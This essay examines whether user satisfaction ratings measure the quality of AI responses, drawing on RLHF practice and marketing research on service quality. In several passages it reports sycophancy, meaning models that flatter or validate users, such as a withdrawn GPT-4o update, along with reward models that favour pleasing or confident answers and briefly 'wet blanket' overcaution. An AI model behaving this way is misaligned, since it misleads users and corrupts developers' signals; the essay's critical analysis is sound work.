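# Do user satisfaction ratings measure the quality of AI responses?

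## What satisfaction ratings are and how AI developers use them

A satisfaction rating is a person's report of how much they liked a service or a response. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI collect these ratings from users and paid raters, and use them to train models and to decide which version of a model to release. Researchers who study other services have long distinguished customer satisfaction from the quality of the service. Whether AI developers need to make the same distinction depends on what their ratings measure.

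A person who asks a chatbot how to get a refund on a bus ticket might give a thumbs-up to a friendly, confident answer whose many references are about the rights of train passengers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar case, in which evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to a question about travel refunds. One of the answers drew an objection from only one evaluator, who found it confusing and its sources unreliable. An analyst who checked that answer's references found passenger rights for trains, material on other countries and companies, and five links to opinions on TripAdvisor.

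In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found similar cases in PRISM, a dataset of survey answers and chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In a sample of 50, they found 12 responses that made factual claims, and nine of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. But when the survey asked participants how an AI should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else, so indifference to the truth is an unlikely explanation for the wrong picks.

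### What raters are asked

The simplest form is the thumbs rating, an optional up or down vote on a response or a conversation. It usually appears as two icons without a question. *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline from Amazon Web Services' design system, Cloudscape, treats the vote as an answer to whether the response was helpful. A thumbs-down then opens a box with reasons to tick and room for a comment. A developer who asks for reasons only after a thumbs-down won't learn why people liked a response.

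Few users rate responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI put a heart, or "Love Reaction", on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one to end a conversation warmly. Nobody knows how many of the other messages users liked.

Researchers more often use star ratings or Likert scales, which offer a row of ordered answers to a fixed question. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) uses several differently worded questions in one study. Raters read a chatbot conversation and give their overall impression, from very positive to very negative. They then say how much they would trust the chatbot's responses and how accurate they think this one is. Finally, the researchers reveal whether the answer was right and ask for the overall impression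 again. A thumbs button in an app normally collects only the first impression, from someone who hasn't been told whether the answer was right.

A preference rating is a choice of the better of two or more responses to the same prompt. In its AI Studio, Google occasionally shows people two responses and asks which they prefer. It says the votes help it understand which outputs users find most helpful, so it treats preference as a sign of helpfulness. Paid annotators get fuller instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, annotators had to consider whether a response was helpful, honest and harmless, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that all of this ended up in a single reward signal. The choice also doesn't show why an annotator preferred a response or how strongly, so one who checked every fact and one who liked the tone can produce the same data point.

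Developers can also infer satisfaction from what users do after an answer, without asking them anything. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) treat users' later messages as feedback on earlier answers. They count praise as positive, and count rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for something the answer left out as negative. In 109 conversations that they labelled by hand, praise was rare and complaints were common, especially later on. Some of the praise came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted messages automatically into praise, complaint or neither, it was correct only 55% of the time. Newer models presumably sort messages more accurately, but users would still praise answers the model should have refused to give.

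Complaints are also an imperfect measure of quality, because people complain about disagreement as well as errors. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used an AI judge to rate whether the position an assistant took was correct. When the assistant disagreed with them, real users pushed back 19.3% of the time if its position was correct and 23.8% if it was incorrect. When it agreed with them, they pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. Pushback was therefore about 12 percentage points higher when the assistant disagreed and about 5 points higher when it was wrong. This analysis was exploratory and depends on the judge's ratings. When a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 150 of the disagreements, the gap was wider, with pushback at 14% for correct positions and 27% for incorrect ones, so these users may have been better at noticing errors than the first count suggests.

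The raters differ too, not just the questions. Users know what they wanted, but they choose when to vote and on what grounds. Han and colleagues argue that because paid annotators follow guidelines, their judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Developers also consult experts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk with a new model before launch and judge whether its behaviour feels right.

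### From a rating to a trained model

Training starts without any ratings. Developers first train a model to predict text in a very large corpus. According to OpenAI, the company then fine-tunes this base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Ratings come in after that, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce responses that people, or a model of people, rate highly. The classic version goes like this:

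1. The developer collects preference ratings. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. This is repeated over many prompts and many people.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts it until the responses that people picked tend to score higher than the ones they turned down.
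3. The assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

In the third step, no person needs to read the responses. A reward model predicts how raters would judge them, and the assistant is trained on those predictions. If the raters tended to reward confident answers, the reward model can learn to give such answers higher scores, even on prompts that no rater saw.

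Developers can also train a reward model on votes on single responses. Han and colleagues did this with a million examples from Meta AI's traffic. They labeled responses with a heart 1 and all others 0, so a response that got no reaction counted as a negative example. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted responses in the training data to 10%. They then combined this reward model with two others trained on annotators' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The language model wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the selected one to update it.

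The researchers chose hearts based on how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down each correlated with retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user sent on the first day, but these are still correlations. At most, they show that hearts are associated with people coming back, which doesn't establish whether the answers were good.

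Developers also use ratings to test a model before launch. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a model to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns in these tests. It also runs automatic evaluations and safety tests. But a developer can use the same kind of rating to train a model and then to test it, in which case a flaw that users like will get through both steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its A/B tests, but the company withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

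A reward model can replace part of the A/B test. Across ten versions of Meta's model, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the hearts their reward model predicted and the change in hearts from live users. They warn, however, that the reward model's score, used alone, would mostly capture positive tone. After release, ratings also feed public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models.

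### How much training still rests on ratings

AI training depends less on human feedback than it used to, though nobody outside the companies can say how much less. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by two Anthropic researchers and two from outside the company, says that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often includes synthetic data that models generate from written principles, but that human feedback still plays "a central role". Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 fits this description. It says that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution and that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection".

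OpenAI describes a similar mixture of reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave) and liked by users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the April 2025 update, explains that OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach the model to apply the Model Spec's principles. OpenAI does not publish how much each signal counts. For mathematics and code, a developer can often replace the rater with an answer key or a program that runs tests. Ratings probably matter most where no such check exists, as with advice, tone and most kinds of writing.

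Written criteria can also depend on human raters. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for models that generate images and other media. An AI system looks at pairs that people have already judged and drafts up to five written rubrics per pair. A verifier then checks whether each rubric supports the person's choice. The resulting reward is based on explicit standards that were selected because they agree with human preferences, whatever the reasons for those preferences.

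### Three senses of quality

Writers on AI responses often use "quality" and "satisfaction" interchangeably. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT use reports that some kinds of message have "higher quality" (quoted in National Review), based on a classifier that measures user satisfaction and on direct user feedback. That finding is reasonable to report, but it can't show whether satisfaction and quality go together, because it defines quality by satisfaction. Answering that question requires keeping three meanings of quality separate.

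A response is correct if what it says is true, or if its code runs and its reasoning holds. An answer key or an expert can check this without asking the user, who may not notice errors at all. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who answered questions with an assistant's help got 67% right when the assistant was correct and 25% when it was wrong. Their ratings of its justifications did not differ significantly between the two cases, and they were slightly more confident in their own answers when it was wrong.

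Fit is whether the response does the task the user wanted, in a usable form, at a sensible length and in a suitable tone. If a user wants a phone number and gets three accurate pages on consumer law, the answer is correct but fits poorly. Ratings have their strongest claim to measure quality here, because the user knows what they wanted and an outsider has to guess. Outsiders seem to guess badly. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's critique of the Chatterji study, notes that human annotators who labelled the quality of interactions reached an agreement of only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

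Later effect is how a response affects the user's health, money, knowledge, relationships or habits after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues study one part of this, whether a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways they may come to regret. Measuring later effect takes time. In a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and reported on their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial still relied on self-reports, but it asked participants how they were doing rather than whether they liked an answer.

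A response can be good in one sense and bad in another. For example, a student who asks for a finished essay may get an accurate one that fully meets the request, but learn nothing from it.

Much of the worry about ratings concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Sycophancy can make a response less correct, as when the model endorses a false claim, or lead to harm later, as when it encourages a bad plan, yet it may also make the response more pleasant to read. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic tracks both sycophancy and the opposite failing, "wet blanket" responses that discourage or moralise too much. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model but gave slightly more wet-blanket responses.

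The question is whether satisfaction ratings track correctness, fit or later effect, and what else influences them. The answer may differ across these three qualities and from task to task. A programmer who runs the code before rating it can judge correctness much better than the traveller with the bus ticket, who rates the answer long before learning at the refund counter whether it was right.

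## The service-quality argument that satisfaction is not quality

Marketing researchers have argued since the 1980s about how customer satisfaction differs from service quality. Many treat satisfaction as a reaction to how a service compared with what the customer expected, and quality as a judgement of how good the service was. If they are right, a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user expected, so two users can rate the same answer differently even if they would agree on how good it is.

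### Satisfaction as a comparison with expectations

Expectancy disconfirmation is the theory that satisfaction depends on how performance compares with what the customer expected. Richard Oliver set out an influential version in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In his model, a customer forms an expectation, uses the service, and notices whether it was better than expected (positive disconfirmation) or worse (negative disconfirmation). Satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the disconfirmation. Satisfaction then influences the customer's attitude to the service and whether they intend to buy it again.

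High expectations can therefore raise or lower satisfaction. They set a higher baseline, so for a given degree of surprise, someone who expected good service ends up more satisfied, but they are also harder to exceed. A company that advertises heavily can't tell from the theory alone whether its customers will end up more satisfied or less.

Oliver tested the model in a two-stage field study of a flu inoculation, and the results supported it both for people who had the shot and for people who didn't. People who get a flu shot can compare how sore their arm is with what they expected, but if they stay well all winter, they can't know whether the vaccine was the reason. Their satisfaction could fit Oliver's model closely and still be poor evidence of whether the shot worked.

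Suppose two people ask a chatbot to summarise a lease, and both get the same summary, which leaves out the penalty for moving out early. One last tried a chatbot in 2023 and expected nonsense. The other uses one every day and expected the summary to cover everything. If the first is pleasantly surprised and the second notices that the summary is a little thin, the first may well rate it higher. Across many users, ratings could stay flat while a model improves if expectations rise as fast as the quality of its responses.

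Users' expectations are more of a problem for thumbs ratings than for preference ratings. When one person compares two responses to the same prompt, they bring the same expectations to both, so most of the effect should cancel out. It won't cancel if the person knows which company made which response, or if reading the first response changes what they expect from the second.

### SERVQUAL

In *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research*, Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1985) defined quality using a comparison similar to the one Oliver used to explain satisfaction. They interviewed 14 executives and held 12 focus groups with customers of banks, credit card companies, stockbrokers and repair firms. They concluded that customers judge a service by the gap between what they expected and what they perceived.

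One woman in the focus groups rated a repair as excellent because the repairman had also explained what had gone wrong and how she could fix it herself next time. A man complained that his bank had refused to cash his payroll cheque, which was dated the next day. When someone else in the group pointed out that the law prevented the bank from cashing it, he replied that nobody at the bank had explained that to him. He thought the service was poor because he had assumed the bank was simply unwilling to cash the cheque. The bank had made the right decision, and a good explanation might have improved its rating without changing that decision. A chatbot that correctly tells a user "no" may likewise get a poor rating if it doesn't explain why.

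Customers also couldn't give a firm credit for things they never saw. A brokerage executive described a rule that banned employees from trading on their own accounts for 48 hours after the firm supplied information. The firm hadn't told its customers about the rule. People in the brokerage focus groups suspected that brokers kept the good deals for themselves.

Three years later the same researchers turned the idea into a questionnaire. Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988), in *SERVQUAL*, started with 97 topics and tried them on 200 people in a shopping mall. They dropped topics whose answers didn't fit with the others, tested the remaining 34 on 200 customers of each of four companies, and ended up with 22. Customers answer each of the 22 twice on a scale from 1 to 7. They first say what firms of this kind should offer, and then how this particular firm performs. The score for each topic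 is:

Q = P − E

P is the rating of the firm's performance, E is the expectation and Q is perceived quality. Scores can run from −6 to +6, and the averages in the study were mostly negative. The 22 topics fall into five dimensions, and the researchers used all five to predict customers' overall rating of the firm. The last column of the table gives each dimension's weight in that prediction, with the range across the four companies.

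| Dimension | What it covers | Topics | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangibles | Facilities, equipment and the appearance of staff | 4 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Reliability | Performing the promised service dependably and accurately | 5 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Responsiveness | Willingness to help, and promptness | 4 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Assurance | Staff's knowledge and courtesy, and whether they inspire trust | 4 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
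| Empathy | Caring, individual attention | 5 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

Reliability had by far the largest weight at all four companies, which is evidence against the idea that customers reward friendly service and don't care whether it works. Empathy had almost no weight, but the researchers warn that it overlapped with reliability and assurance, so the calculation may understate it. Customers were also rating reliability only as they saw it. A bank customer who never finds an error in their statement will rate the bank's records as accurate, whether or not they are.

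Parasuraman and colleagues defined perceived quality as a lasting judgement about a firm, while satisfaction concerns a single transaction. Some people in their earlier focus groups had been satisfied with a particular service from a firm they didn't consider high quality. The two concepts also involve different expectations. In satisfaction research, expectations are usually what customers predict will happen, whereas in SERVQUAL they are what customers think firms should offer. By these definitions, a thumbs vote on one response measures satisfaction. *When Should I Trust This?* asked people how much they would trust a chatbot's responses in general, which comes closer to measuring perceived quality.

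### The dispute over the gap score

SERVQUAL spread quickly to places such as hospitals, tyre shops and public recreation programmes, and critics soon objected to the way it subtracts expectation ratings from performance ratings. Kenneth Teas, a marketing researcher, pointed out in 1993 that six different pairs of answers produce a gap of −1, from a performance of 1 and an expectation of 2 up to a performance of 6 and an expectation of 7. SERVQUAL therefore gives the same score to a firm whose customers expected poor service and got slightly worse as to a firm whose customers expected the best and nearly got it, though few people would say that the two firms offer equally good service.

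Joseph Cronin and Steven Taylor had already argued more broadly in *Measuring Service Quality* (1992) that SERVQUAL confuses satisfaction with attitude. It measures the gap between expectation and performance, which theories of satisfaction use to explain satisfaction. They saw perceived quality as an attitude, meaning a fairly stable evaluation, and thought it should be measured by asking customers how well the firm performs. Their version, SERVPERF, kept the performance questions and dropped the ones about expectations, which halved the survey's length.

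They compared the two versions among customers of banks, pest control firms, dry cleaners and fast-food restaurants. The performance-only version better explained customers' overall ratings of the firms' quality. In a 1994 follow-up, they argued that SERVQUAL measured neither service quality nor satisfaction, but at best one kind of disconfirmation. *Performance-only measurement of service quality* (2002) replicated and extended their work.

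Cronin and Taylor also tested how the two concepts relate. Their results suggested that customers are satisfied because they judge a service to be good. Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed the reverse in 1988, that satisfying experiences add up over time to a belief that the firm is good. These accounts needn't conflict, since a good meal can leave a diner satisfied tonight, and ten such meals can convince the diner that the restaurant is good. But the 1993 paper *Customer Satisfaction and Service Quality: Two Constructs or One?* reported that researchers didn't agree on whether satisfaction and quality were separate at all.

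Cronin and Taylor also found that satisfaction had a larger effect than perceived quality on whether customers intended to buy again. A company that wants people to return therefore has a commercial reason to track satisfaction, even if it knows that satisfaction and quality are different. Han and colleagues followed the same logic when they chose hearts as a training signal for Meta AI.

Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry, who developed SERVQUAL, defended it mainly as a tool for diagnosis. Suppose customers rate a firm's promptness and the accuracy of its records at 5 each. On a performance-only survey the two look equally good. If the same customers expected 5 for promptness and 7 for records, the gaps are 0 and −2, and the manager knows where to spend money. The marketing researcher Kevin Elliott compared SERVQUAL with a performance-only scale and also concluded that SERVQUAL may be more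 useful for such decisions. This is a good reason for a manager to ask about expectations, but it doesn't show that the gap is the quality of the service, since a firm can close a gap by persuading its customers to expect less.

Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1994), in *Alternative Scales for Measuring Service Quality*, also revised their definition of an expectation to distinguish the service a customer desires from the minimum the customer will accept. They called the range between the two the zone of tolerance. They designed three questionnaire formats to measure both levels and collected 3,069 replies from customers of a computer manufacturer, a retail chain, a car insurer and a life insurer.

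In the trial run with the retail chain, customers using one format compared the service directly with the desired level and with the minimum level. The desired level is higher by definition, so any service should look worse against it, but on a number of questions the average answers came out the other way round. Customers also found this format harder and were less sure that their answers meant anything. The inconsistency disappeared when customers rated the desired level, the minimum level and the service on separate scales and the researchers did the subtraction. People seem to find it difficult to hold a standard in mind and report only the difference from it. Users have to make that kind of judgement with a thumbs button too, without being told which standard to use.

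Boulding and colleagues (1993) helped explain the confusion over expectations. They ran a laboratory experiment that followed participants over time, then a field survey, and measured what people thought a service would be like separately from what they thought it should be like. People who predicted good service tended to perceive better service, while those who believed firms ought to provide better service tended to perceive worse. In their model, expectations affect judged quality by changing how people perceive the performance, rather than by being subtracted from those perceptions.

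That result counts against the SERVQUAL formula, but it doesn't make the performance-only scale a good measure of what the firm delivered. If people's predictions affect what they notice, their answers about performance partly reflect their expectations, even when the survey doesn't ask about expectations. A user who has heard that a new model is brilliant may read the same answer more generously than one who has heard that it makes things up.

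### What customers receive and how they receive it

The Finnish researcher Christian Grönroos instead divided service quality into two parts. Technical quality is what the customer receives, such as a repaired car or a cashed cheque, and functional quality is how the firm delivers it. When the traveller asks a chatbot about a refund, the technical quality of the answer is whether it describes the right rules and leads to the money. Its functional quality includes how quickly it arrives, how clearly it reads and how patient the chatbot sounds when answering a follow-up question.

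Most of SERVQUAL is about functional quality. Richard and Allaway (1993) tested how much this focus matters by adapting the 22 SERVQUAL topics to home-delivered pizza. The answers explained 45% of the variance in customers' choices. They then added six questions about the pizza itself, covering things like the flavour of the sauce and the quality of the ingredients. Together, the two sets explained 71.5%. Adding questions always raises this figure a little, but 26.5 percentage points is a lot for six questions.

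A survey that asks whether an assistant was fast, polite and easy to understand may leave out much of what decides whether people use it again. An overall rating avoids this problem because users can consider both the content and the manner of the answer, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The pizza study is a limited guide to AI because it relied on customers to judge the outcome. That worked because customers can tell whether a sauce has any flavour, but much of what people ask of a chatbot has credence quality, which customers can't judge reliably even after receiving the service. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1985 that a firm's competence was hard to judge in this way, and proposed that customers typically rely on things they can experience, such as courtesy and responsiveness. Their focus groups alone couldn't establish this, so it remained a proposition for later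 researchers to test. If it is correct, functional quality will have the most influence on ratings where users are least able to check the technical quality.

### Three states of quality

Golder, Mitra and Moorman (2012), in *What Is Quality?*, tried to combine the ways in which engineers, economists and marketers use the word. They describe three states of quality, each of which compares performance with a standard:

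- Produced quality compares what the firm made with the firm's own design.
- Experienced quality compares what the firm delivered with the customer's ideal.
- Evaluated quality compares what the customer perceived with that same ideal, added up over all the features of the product or service.

"Experienced" refers to what reached the customer, including features the customer didn't notice. The label is confusing because it suggests a feeling. Satisfaction comes after all three, when the customer also considers what competing firms ought to provide.

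For an AI assistant, produced quality might be whether a response follows the developer's written specification. Experienced quality would include whether the response stated the correct refund rule, since that is what the traveller wanted. Evaluated quality is whether the traveller thought the answer was good. If the specification is poor, a response can have high produced quality but low experienced quality. A fluent but wrong response can have high evaluated quality despite its low experienced quality.

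Golder and colleagues give several reasons why customers' perceptions differ from what the firm delivered. One is measurement knowledge, which they define as a customer's ability to assess performance with little bias or random error, relative to more objective measures. Another is measurement motivation, the desire to make that assessment. A user who can't read Python lacks the knowledge to review an AI-written script, while an experienced programmer may not bother to review one that they will run only once. Better instructions or a small payment might make the programmer's ratings more accurate, but would do little for the other user's. Customers' emotions and predictions also filter their perceptions, which is consistent with what Boulding and colleagues found.

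The kind of feature being rated also matters. Golder and colleagues call a feature universal if everyone wants the same thing and it can be measured unambiguously. Correct arithmetic would be an example. People want different things from a preference feature, such as the length of an answer, but can agree on how much of it there is. With idiosyncratic features, tastes differ and measurement is ambiguous. Wit is probably one of these. An answer key is the obvious way to check arithmetic, but the best way to find out whether a joke amused someone is to ask them. A single rating of a whole response covers all three kinds of feature at once.

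According to the paper, firms are both more able and more motivated than customers to measure experienced quality. This seems right about ability, since a company can run thousands of generated programs or hire lawyers to read legal answers, which no ordinary user could do. The motivation is less certain, because a firm whose sales depend on satisfaction has less reason to look for defects that its customers don't notice. Golder and colleagues also point out that a firm with poor evaluations can respond without changing the product, because the problem may be how customers perceive it. Sometimes that means explaining a real strength more clearly, as the bank should have done with the payroll cheque. But a firm could also try to make a mediocre product look better.

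### Noise and skew in satisfaction surveys

Satisfaction surveys have well-known faults even as measures of satisfaction. Scores bunch at the top of the scale. Claes Fornell reported this skew as a general pattern in *The Quality of Economic Output* (1995) and suggested that it is a condition of a free market. Customers who can leave a firm they dislike tend to do so, and those who remain to be surveyed are mostly content. If so, the scores may be accurate for the customers who stayed, but they leave out those who left. Chatbot ratings could be skewed in the same way, since people who find a chatbot useless stop using it.

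Skew also makes it hard to tell good from excellent, because so many customers choose one of the top two ratings. The order and wording of the questions can also shift the answers. Customers who are asked about a late delivery just before they rate their overall satisfaction will be thinking about the delay.

Individual scores are also unstable. Dawes, Stocchi and Dall'Olmo Riley (2020), in *Over-Time Variation in Individual's Customer Satisfaction scores*, used data from 12,876 members of a furniture retailer's loyalty scheme in Germany, who answered the same three questions twice, six weeks apart, with no recorded purchase in between. On average, only 49% gave the same score on the 7-point scale both times. Some may have browsed in a shop or bought something without their loyalty card, but that is unlikely to explain so much change.

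Low scores were the least stable. Only 44% of people who gave a score from 1 to 3 were still in that range six weeks later, while 82% of those who gave a 6 or 7 did so again. People who first answered 2 on overall satisfaction averaged 3.4 the second time. This is regression to the mean. An unusually low score often reflects a bad mood or a slip as well as a low opinion, and the bad mood is unlikely to recur at the second survey. A firm that phones all its unhappy customers and then surveys them again will see their scores rise, even if the calls had no effect.

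But the average score on each question didn't change between surveys. For overall satisfaction, it was 5.8 both times. So this random variation is a smaller problem for an AI company with millions of ratings than for a manager deciding what to do about one angry customer. Dawes and colleagues recommend averaging two surveys before relating a person's score to their later behavior. But averaging can't remove an error that raters share. If most users overrate confident answers, the average score for those answers will be too high even with a million ratings.

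### Is there any quality beyond what customers perceive?

Some marketing researchers would reject the idea of an inflated score. Golder and colleagues quote Valarie Zeithaml, who co-developed SERVQUAL, as writing in 1988 that "objective quality may not exist because all quality is perceived by someone". A specification lists what an engineer thought important, and an expert review is the expert's own perception. When experts and customers disagree, calling the experts' view "objective" may only mean preferring one group to another.

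The perceived-quality view is close to correct about fit. Operations researchers have long defined quality as conformance to a specification or as the reliability of a firm's internal processes, even though many customers find these processes meaningless. AI developers can make the same mistake. If a test rewards exhaustive answers, a short answer will score badly even when it is what the user needed, and the user's judgement is then a better measure of quality than the test score.

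The view that all quality is perceived works much less well for correctness. Whether the rail company pays the refund or a program crashes doesn't depend on how the user felt about the answer. Human judgement still comes into it, since somebody has to decide that refund rules are worth testing and write the answer key. Later effects are a mixed case, because a person is often the best authority on whether they feel lonelier after a month with a chatbot. A customer's perceptions can also change. The traveller who was pleased with the answer in the evening may be furious at the refund counter the next morning, and someone who holds that all quality is perceived still has to choose which perception to count.

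Research on service quality supports a narrower claim than the one in many introductory accounts, which describe satisfaction as an indirect measure of quality. In 1988 Parasuraman and colleagues recommended measuring customers' perceptions because they had no objective measure of service quality comparable to counting defects in a manufactured product, but they wrote that perceived quality "differs from objective quality". Fornell describes satisfaction as a measure of the quality of a country's economic output, but assumes the link between the two. Cronin and Taylor come closest to justifying that link. If quality causes satisfaction, then satisfaction is evidence of quality. Expectations and unexplained decisions also affect satisfaction here, and the more such other causes vary, the weaker that evidence is.

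But the quality that Cronin and Taylor measured was a customer's judgement, and this is the main weakness of the whole literature as an argument about AI ratings. SERVQUAL was checked against customers' overall rating of the firm, whether they would recommend it and whether they had ever reported a problem with it. In the pizza study, customers rated both the delivery and the pizza. When these researchers conclude that satisfaction and quality are distinct, they usually mean that two of the customer's opinions are distinct, and a customer who is wrong about a service can be wrong in both.

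The literature therefore gives good reasons to expect that satisfaction ratings will sometimes fail to reflect the quality of a response, but it doesn't show how often. Finding out requires measuring quality without asking the customer, for example by having a second mechanic inspect the brakes, and then comparing the result with the customer's rating.

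## A simple model of what a rating measures

Before comparing ratings with independent measurements of quality, it helps to write down what might go into a rating. A simple version is a weighted sum:

R = aQ + bP + cE + L + ε

R is the rating and Q is the quality of the response. P is the response's pleasingness, meaning whatever people enjoy about it apart from its quality, such as a compliment to the user. E is what the rater expected, L is how leniently they usually rate, and ε is noise, such as an accidental tap. The weights a, b and c set how much the terms they multiply affect the rating. In Oliver's theory, c could be positive or negative.

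Golder and colleagues give an example of how much expectations can affect satisfaction. Guests may be equally satisfied with Motel 6, a budget chain, and the Four Seasons, a luxury one, even though they know the Four Seasons is better. Guests compare the Four Seasons with other five-star hotels, so it needs much higher quality to earn the same satisfaction.

Q can stand for correctness, fit or later effect, and what counts as P depends on which one we choose. In a chatbot's reply to a grieving user, a kind tone is part of fit, but it has no bearing on whether the medical facts are correct.

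### Indirect, contaminated and confounded ratings

People who object that satisfaction ratings don't measure quality may have any of three problems in mind.

Ratings, like most measurements, are indirect, because quality affects them only through what the rater perceives. A mercury thermometer is also indirect. It shows temperature through the expansion of a liquid, and it works because the expansion follows the temperature closely. Users' perceptions may not follow quality nearly as well. Suppose the correlation between the real quality of legal answers and users' perception of it is 0.5, and the correlation between perception and rating is 0.8. If quality affects the rating only through perception, its correlation with the rating is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Golder and colleagues suggest that people who can't assess a feature, or don't care to, rely on what they expected it to be like. In the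 extreme case, ratings of legal answers would mostly measure the chatbot's reputation.

A rating is contaminated if it depends on something that isn't part of the quality in question. In the equation, this means b isn't zero.

A rating is confounded, in the strict sense, if a third factor affects both the quality and the rating. Question difficulty is probably one such factor. Hard questions get worse answers, and they may also frustrate or confuse users, who then give any answer a lower rating. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and users can't tell good answers from bad ones. Within each group, quality and ratings are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, but both averages are 2 points higher for the easy questions. If an analyst pools the two groups, the correlation between quality and ratings is 0.5. The analyst could mistake this for evidence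 that users recognise quality, although the correlation comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

Confounding can also hide a real connection between quality and ratings. If paying customers get a better model but expect more for their money, their ratings may be no higher than those of free users, who get worse answers.

Flattery that raises a rating without affecting quality is a contaminant rather than a confounder. The distinction matters because comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty but not the effect of flattery.

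### How contamination affects choices and correlations

Suppose a person rates two answers to the same question, and each rating is R = Q + 0.5P, so a point of pleasingness counts half as much as a point of quality. The 0.5 is illustrative, as are the other numbers in the worked examples.

| Response | Quality | Pleasingness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 7.0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

B is the worse answer but gets the higher rating. Its lead of 3 in pleasingness adds 1.5 to its rating, while its lower quality takes away only 1. If A's quality were 7, A would win despite being much less pleasing. This rater will pick the better answer whenever the gap in quality is more than half the gap in pleasingness. Ratings like these would filter out terrible answers but be much less reliable for choosing between two fairly good ones.

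Across many responses, the damage depends on whether quality and pleasingness go together. Put both on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let R = 0.8Q + 0.6P. If Q and P are independent, the variance of R is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with quality is 0.80. If Q and P have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because the honest answer is often unwelcome, the correlation between ratings and quality is lower:

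(0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √(1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5 / √0.52 ≈ 0.69

If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.80 means that the better of two randomly chosen responses gets the higher rating about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.69, this happens about 74% of the time.

If the correlation between quality and pleasingness were +0.5, the correlation between ratings and quality would be about 0.90, even though raters give pleasingness the same weight as before. So a high correlation between ratings and quality doesn't prove that raters ignore pleasingness. The pleasing answers in the sample may just have been mostly the good ones.

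### What cancels in a comparison

Developers usually turn preference ratings into reward scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from their results. It gives the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B:

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward, a score for each response. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards are the ratings in the table, 7.5 for B and 7.0 for A, raters choose B about 62% of the time. Training a reward model reverses this calculation by searching for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the score then represents whatever aspects of the response the annotators used to choose. With a few thousand raters, the 62% majority for B is unmistakable, and the reward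 model will reliably rank B, the worse answer, higher.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Leaving out noise, that difference is:

R(A) − R(B) = a(Q(A) − Q(B)) + b(P(A) − P(B))

When a rater compares two responses to the same question, the rater's leniency and the question's difficulty affect both ratings equally, so they cancel out. The rater's expectations also cancel out if they were the same for both responses. Differences in quality and pleasingness remain, so pleasingness contaminates preference ratings just as it does other ratings.

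The subtraction also removes useful information about how high both scores are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that choices determine rewards only up to an added constant, so scores of −92.5 and −93 predict the same choices as 7.5 and 7. A preference rating therefore shows which answer someone liked better, but not whether either answer was good.

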